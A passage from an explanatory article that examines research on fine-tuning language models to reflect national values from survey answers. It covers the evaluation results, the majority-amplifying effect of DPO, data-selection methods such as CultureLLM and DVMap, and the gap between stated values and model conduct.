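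The team checked a sample of 50 pairs and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers. The data had occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from the generated replies 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% from the original answers, so the replies kept most of the information about country. But nobody asked the respondents whether they preferred the replies written on their behalf.

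The conversion also removes most of the information about how strongly people feel. The language model was instructed to take sides and avoid sounding neutral, so ratings of 6 and 10 out of 10 for divorce could both become confident speeches in favour of it.

The instructions also apply to discriminatory answers. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women or that bribery is justifiable, the dataset contains arguments for that position. Agarwal and colleagues did this deliberately and leave it to others to decide how to handle controversial values. Faithful copying is the right choice for studying what people believe, but a developer who trains a public chatbot on the same data needs a further reason to teach it those arguments.

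### How close the trained models came

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using roughly 18,000 pairs for each. They scored the trained models against GLOBE's nine dimensions to see whether the training carried over to another framework. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally, and GPT-5 Mini, a language model, rated each response from 1 to 7. The error for a country is the average gap between the model's nine mean ratings and that country's GLOBE scores.

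Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Merely telling the untrained model where the user was from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. For India, the team also tested training data from the same procedure with invented Indian characters in place of survey respondents:

| Model for India | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs based on invented characters | 1.213 | 7.0% |
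| 5,000 pairs based on survey answers | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All pairs based on survey answers | 0.943 | 27.7% |

This is good evidence that the survey answers contribute something that a language model's general idea of Indians doesn't. But the gains depend on the base model. For Brazil, the same training reduced the error of two Qwen models by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

The Indian model's error of 0.943 is still large. The five countries' real GLOBE profiles are 0.494 apart on average, so the model is almost twice as far from India's real profile as these countries are from one another.

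The five trained models are also much more alike than the countries are. The average distance between the models is 0.089, or 18% of the distance between the real profiles. If the other four models are about that far from the Indian one, each has an error for India of at most about 1.03 (the Indian model's 0.943 plus 0.089), which is at least about a fifth lower than the untrained model's 1.304. Most of India's improvement therefore seems to come from a change that all five models share, and only a small part from anything specific to India. Training a model on Japanese answers and scoring it against India would be a useful control.

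GLOBE is also an imperfect measure. Its scores come from middle managers rather than the general population, and the result depends on whether the target is the managers' view of how society is or how it should be. GPT-5 Mini, which rated the responses, was also one of the models that wrote the training data, but this is probably a minor problem because two stronger models gave nearly the same ratings.

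On gender equality, training changed very little on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this dimension conflicts with safety norms the base model already had. If so, those norms can keep a model from learning the discriminatory parts of its training data. But designers can't count on this, and it also means the model hasn't learned the target they chose.

### What the human evaluators judged

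The team also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each saw ten dilemmas with replies from two models and chose the reply more typical of values commonly held in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model over the untrained one was 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil it was 0.58, which wasn't significantly above chance. Another comparison used a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose directly between chatbot replies. The probability in that comparison was higher in India, but the overall figure of 0.57 wasn't significantly above chance.

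The difference would probably be harder to notice in everyday use, because the researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. The evaluators also weren't typical of their countries. Of the 68 Indians, 52 were under 30 and 53 were men.

The question evaluators were asked matters more than the sample. They judged what is typical of their country, which isn't the same as what they would want from an assistant. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A reply can also seem typical because it fits a stereotype people hold about their own country. The result supports the claim that training moved the models towards a recognisable national image, but it doesn't show that people in those countries would prefer to use them.

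### Why preference training flattens differences

The training method may explain part of the lost variation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies by minimising:

loss = −log σ(β × (*g*₁ − *g*₂)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *g*₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and *g*₂ is the same quantity for the rejected reply. β, which the team set to 0.1 for Llama, controls how far the model may move from where it started.

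Suppose the original model is equally likely to give reply A or reply B, and 70% of respondents prefer A. The average loss is lowest when σ(β × (*g*₁ − *g*₂)) equals 0.7, taking A as the preferred reply. The trained model's odds of giving A over B are then (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, so ideally the model would give A 70% of the time.

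| Respondents who favour A | Ideal DPO result | Ideal supervised result |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12% | 45% |
| 55% | 88% | 55% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 70% |
| 80% | Over 99.99% | 80% |

If DPO trained a model on each country's survey answers, two countries where 70% and 80% favour reply A would get practically identical models, while countries at 45% and 55% would get nearly opposite ones. In all four, the model would almost never give the minority's reply. DPO thus aggregates answers in a way that gives the majority far more than its share of influence, even though the data include every respondent's answers.

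Real training stops well short of this ideal, and each PLURAL respondent has different dilemmas, so the effect there should be weaker. But the experiments are consistent with it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 23% of the distance between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. That is still a small share, and more distance doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since models can also move apart in the wrong directions.

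### Averaging first, or keeping only those who agree

CultureLLM, which Cheng Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, used a simpler method. They started with 50 WVS questions, generated reworded versions of them, and trained a model for each of nine cultures on that culture's typical answers. The trained models did better than GPT-3.5 across 60 datasets, many of which involved tasks such as recognising offensive language. This is closer to evidence of prediction than of changed values, because a moderator can know what Koreans find offensive without sharing their view. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that country-level answers leave out variation within each country. CultureLLM removes that variation before training by using only typical answers.

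DVMap, a method from May 2026, keeps only demographic groups whose members largely agree. This is sensible because if older rural women are evenly divided on a question, knowing that someone belongs to that group doesn't help predict her answer, and training on such cases may teach a model mostly noise.

Yet this kind of selection can change the target a great deal. In an invented example, four groups of equal size answer a question about divorce, and a designer keeps any group in which at least 75% give the same answer:

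| Group | Accept divorce | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Younger urban | 85% | Yes |
| Younger rural | 60% | No |
| Older urban | 55% | No |
| Older rural | 40% | No |

In the whole population, 60% of people accept divorce, compared with 85% in the remaining data. Those data leave out the only group with a majority against divorce and the two groups that lean only slightly towards accepting it. If the model learns only the majority answer of each remaining group, it also does not learn the view of the 15% of younger urban people who reject divorce.

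The selection removes the cases in which a pluralistic target matters most. It can also inflate the model's test scores if researchers test it on similarly selected groups, partly because those groups are easy to predict. A designer could still use the method for questions on which people mostly agree, if the system treats the missing questions as disputed instead of guessing the answers.

### From answers to conduct

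None of this shows how a trained model acts. In one dilemma from the GLOBE test, a senior post is open, and applying would mean competing with colleagues. A model can write that it would rather not apply, but it has no colleagues and gives up nothing by declining. Its reply is still a statement of values, though the setting is more realistic than a questionnaire.

Survey-to-Behavior, a 2025 paper, comes closer to testing how models act. The researchers had open models rate descriptions of 20 human values, then trained them to give different ratings. After this training, the models also judged moral conflicts from Reddit posts differently and made different choices in text-based adventure games. This is the best evidence so far that training on survey answers alone can influence what a model does in other situations.

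That is still far from a value target. Getting a model to give a value more weight only requires movement in the right direction, but matching a population requires the right amount of movement on many values at once, including the trade-offs between them, which ratings don't capture. A text game is also a poor guide to how a system will screen real job applications.

Khan and colleagues' hiring experiment suggests that models' conduct is hard even to measure. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which applicant they preferred. Requiring the models to explain their reasoning before answering significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling them they were a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. A company that checked its hiring system with one prompt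 couldn't assume the system would favour the same applicants with another.

A direct test would give survey respondents and models the same decisions, in several wordings. If a model trained on Malaysian answers chose more like Malaysians than either the untrained model or a model trained on Brazilian answers did, it would have learned something specific about how Malaysians act on their values. But a mismatch would be ambiguous, because people don't always act on their answers either. For example, a car that learned from the answers of Seth Baum's fast-driving environmentalist would drive slowly, and she might not want to use it.
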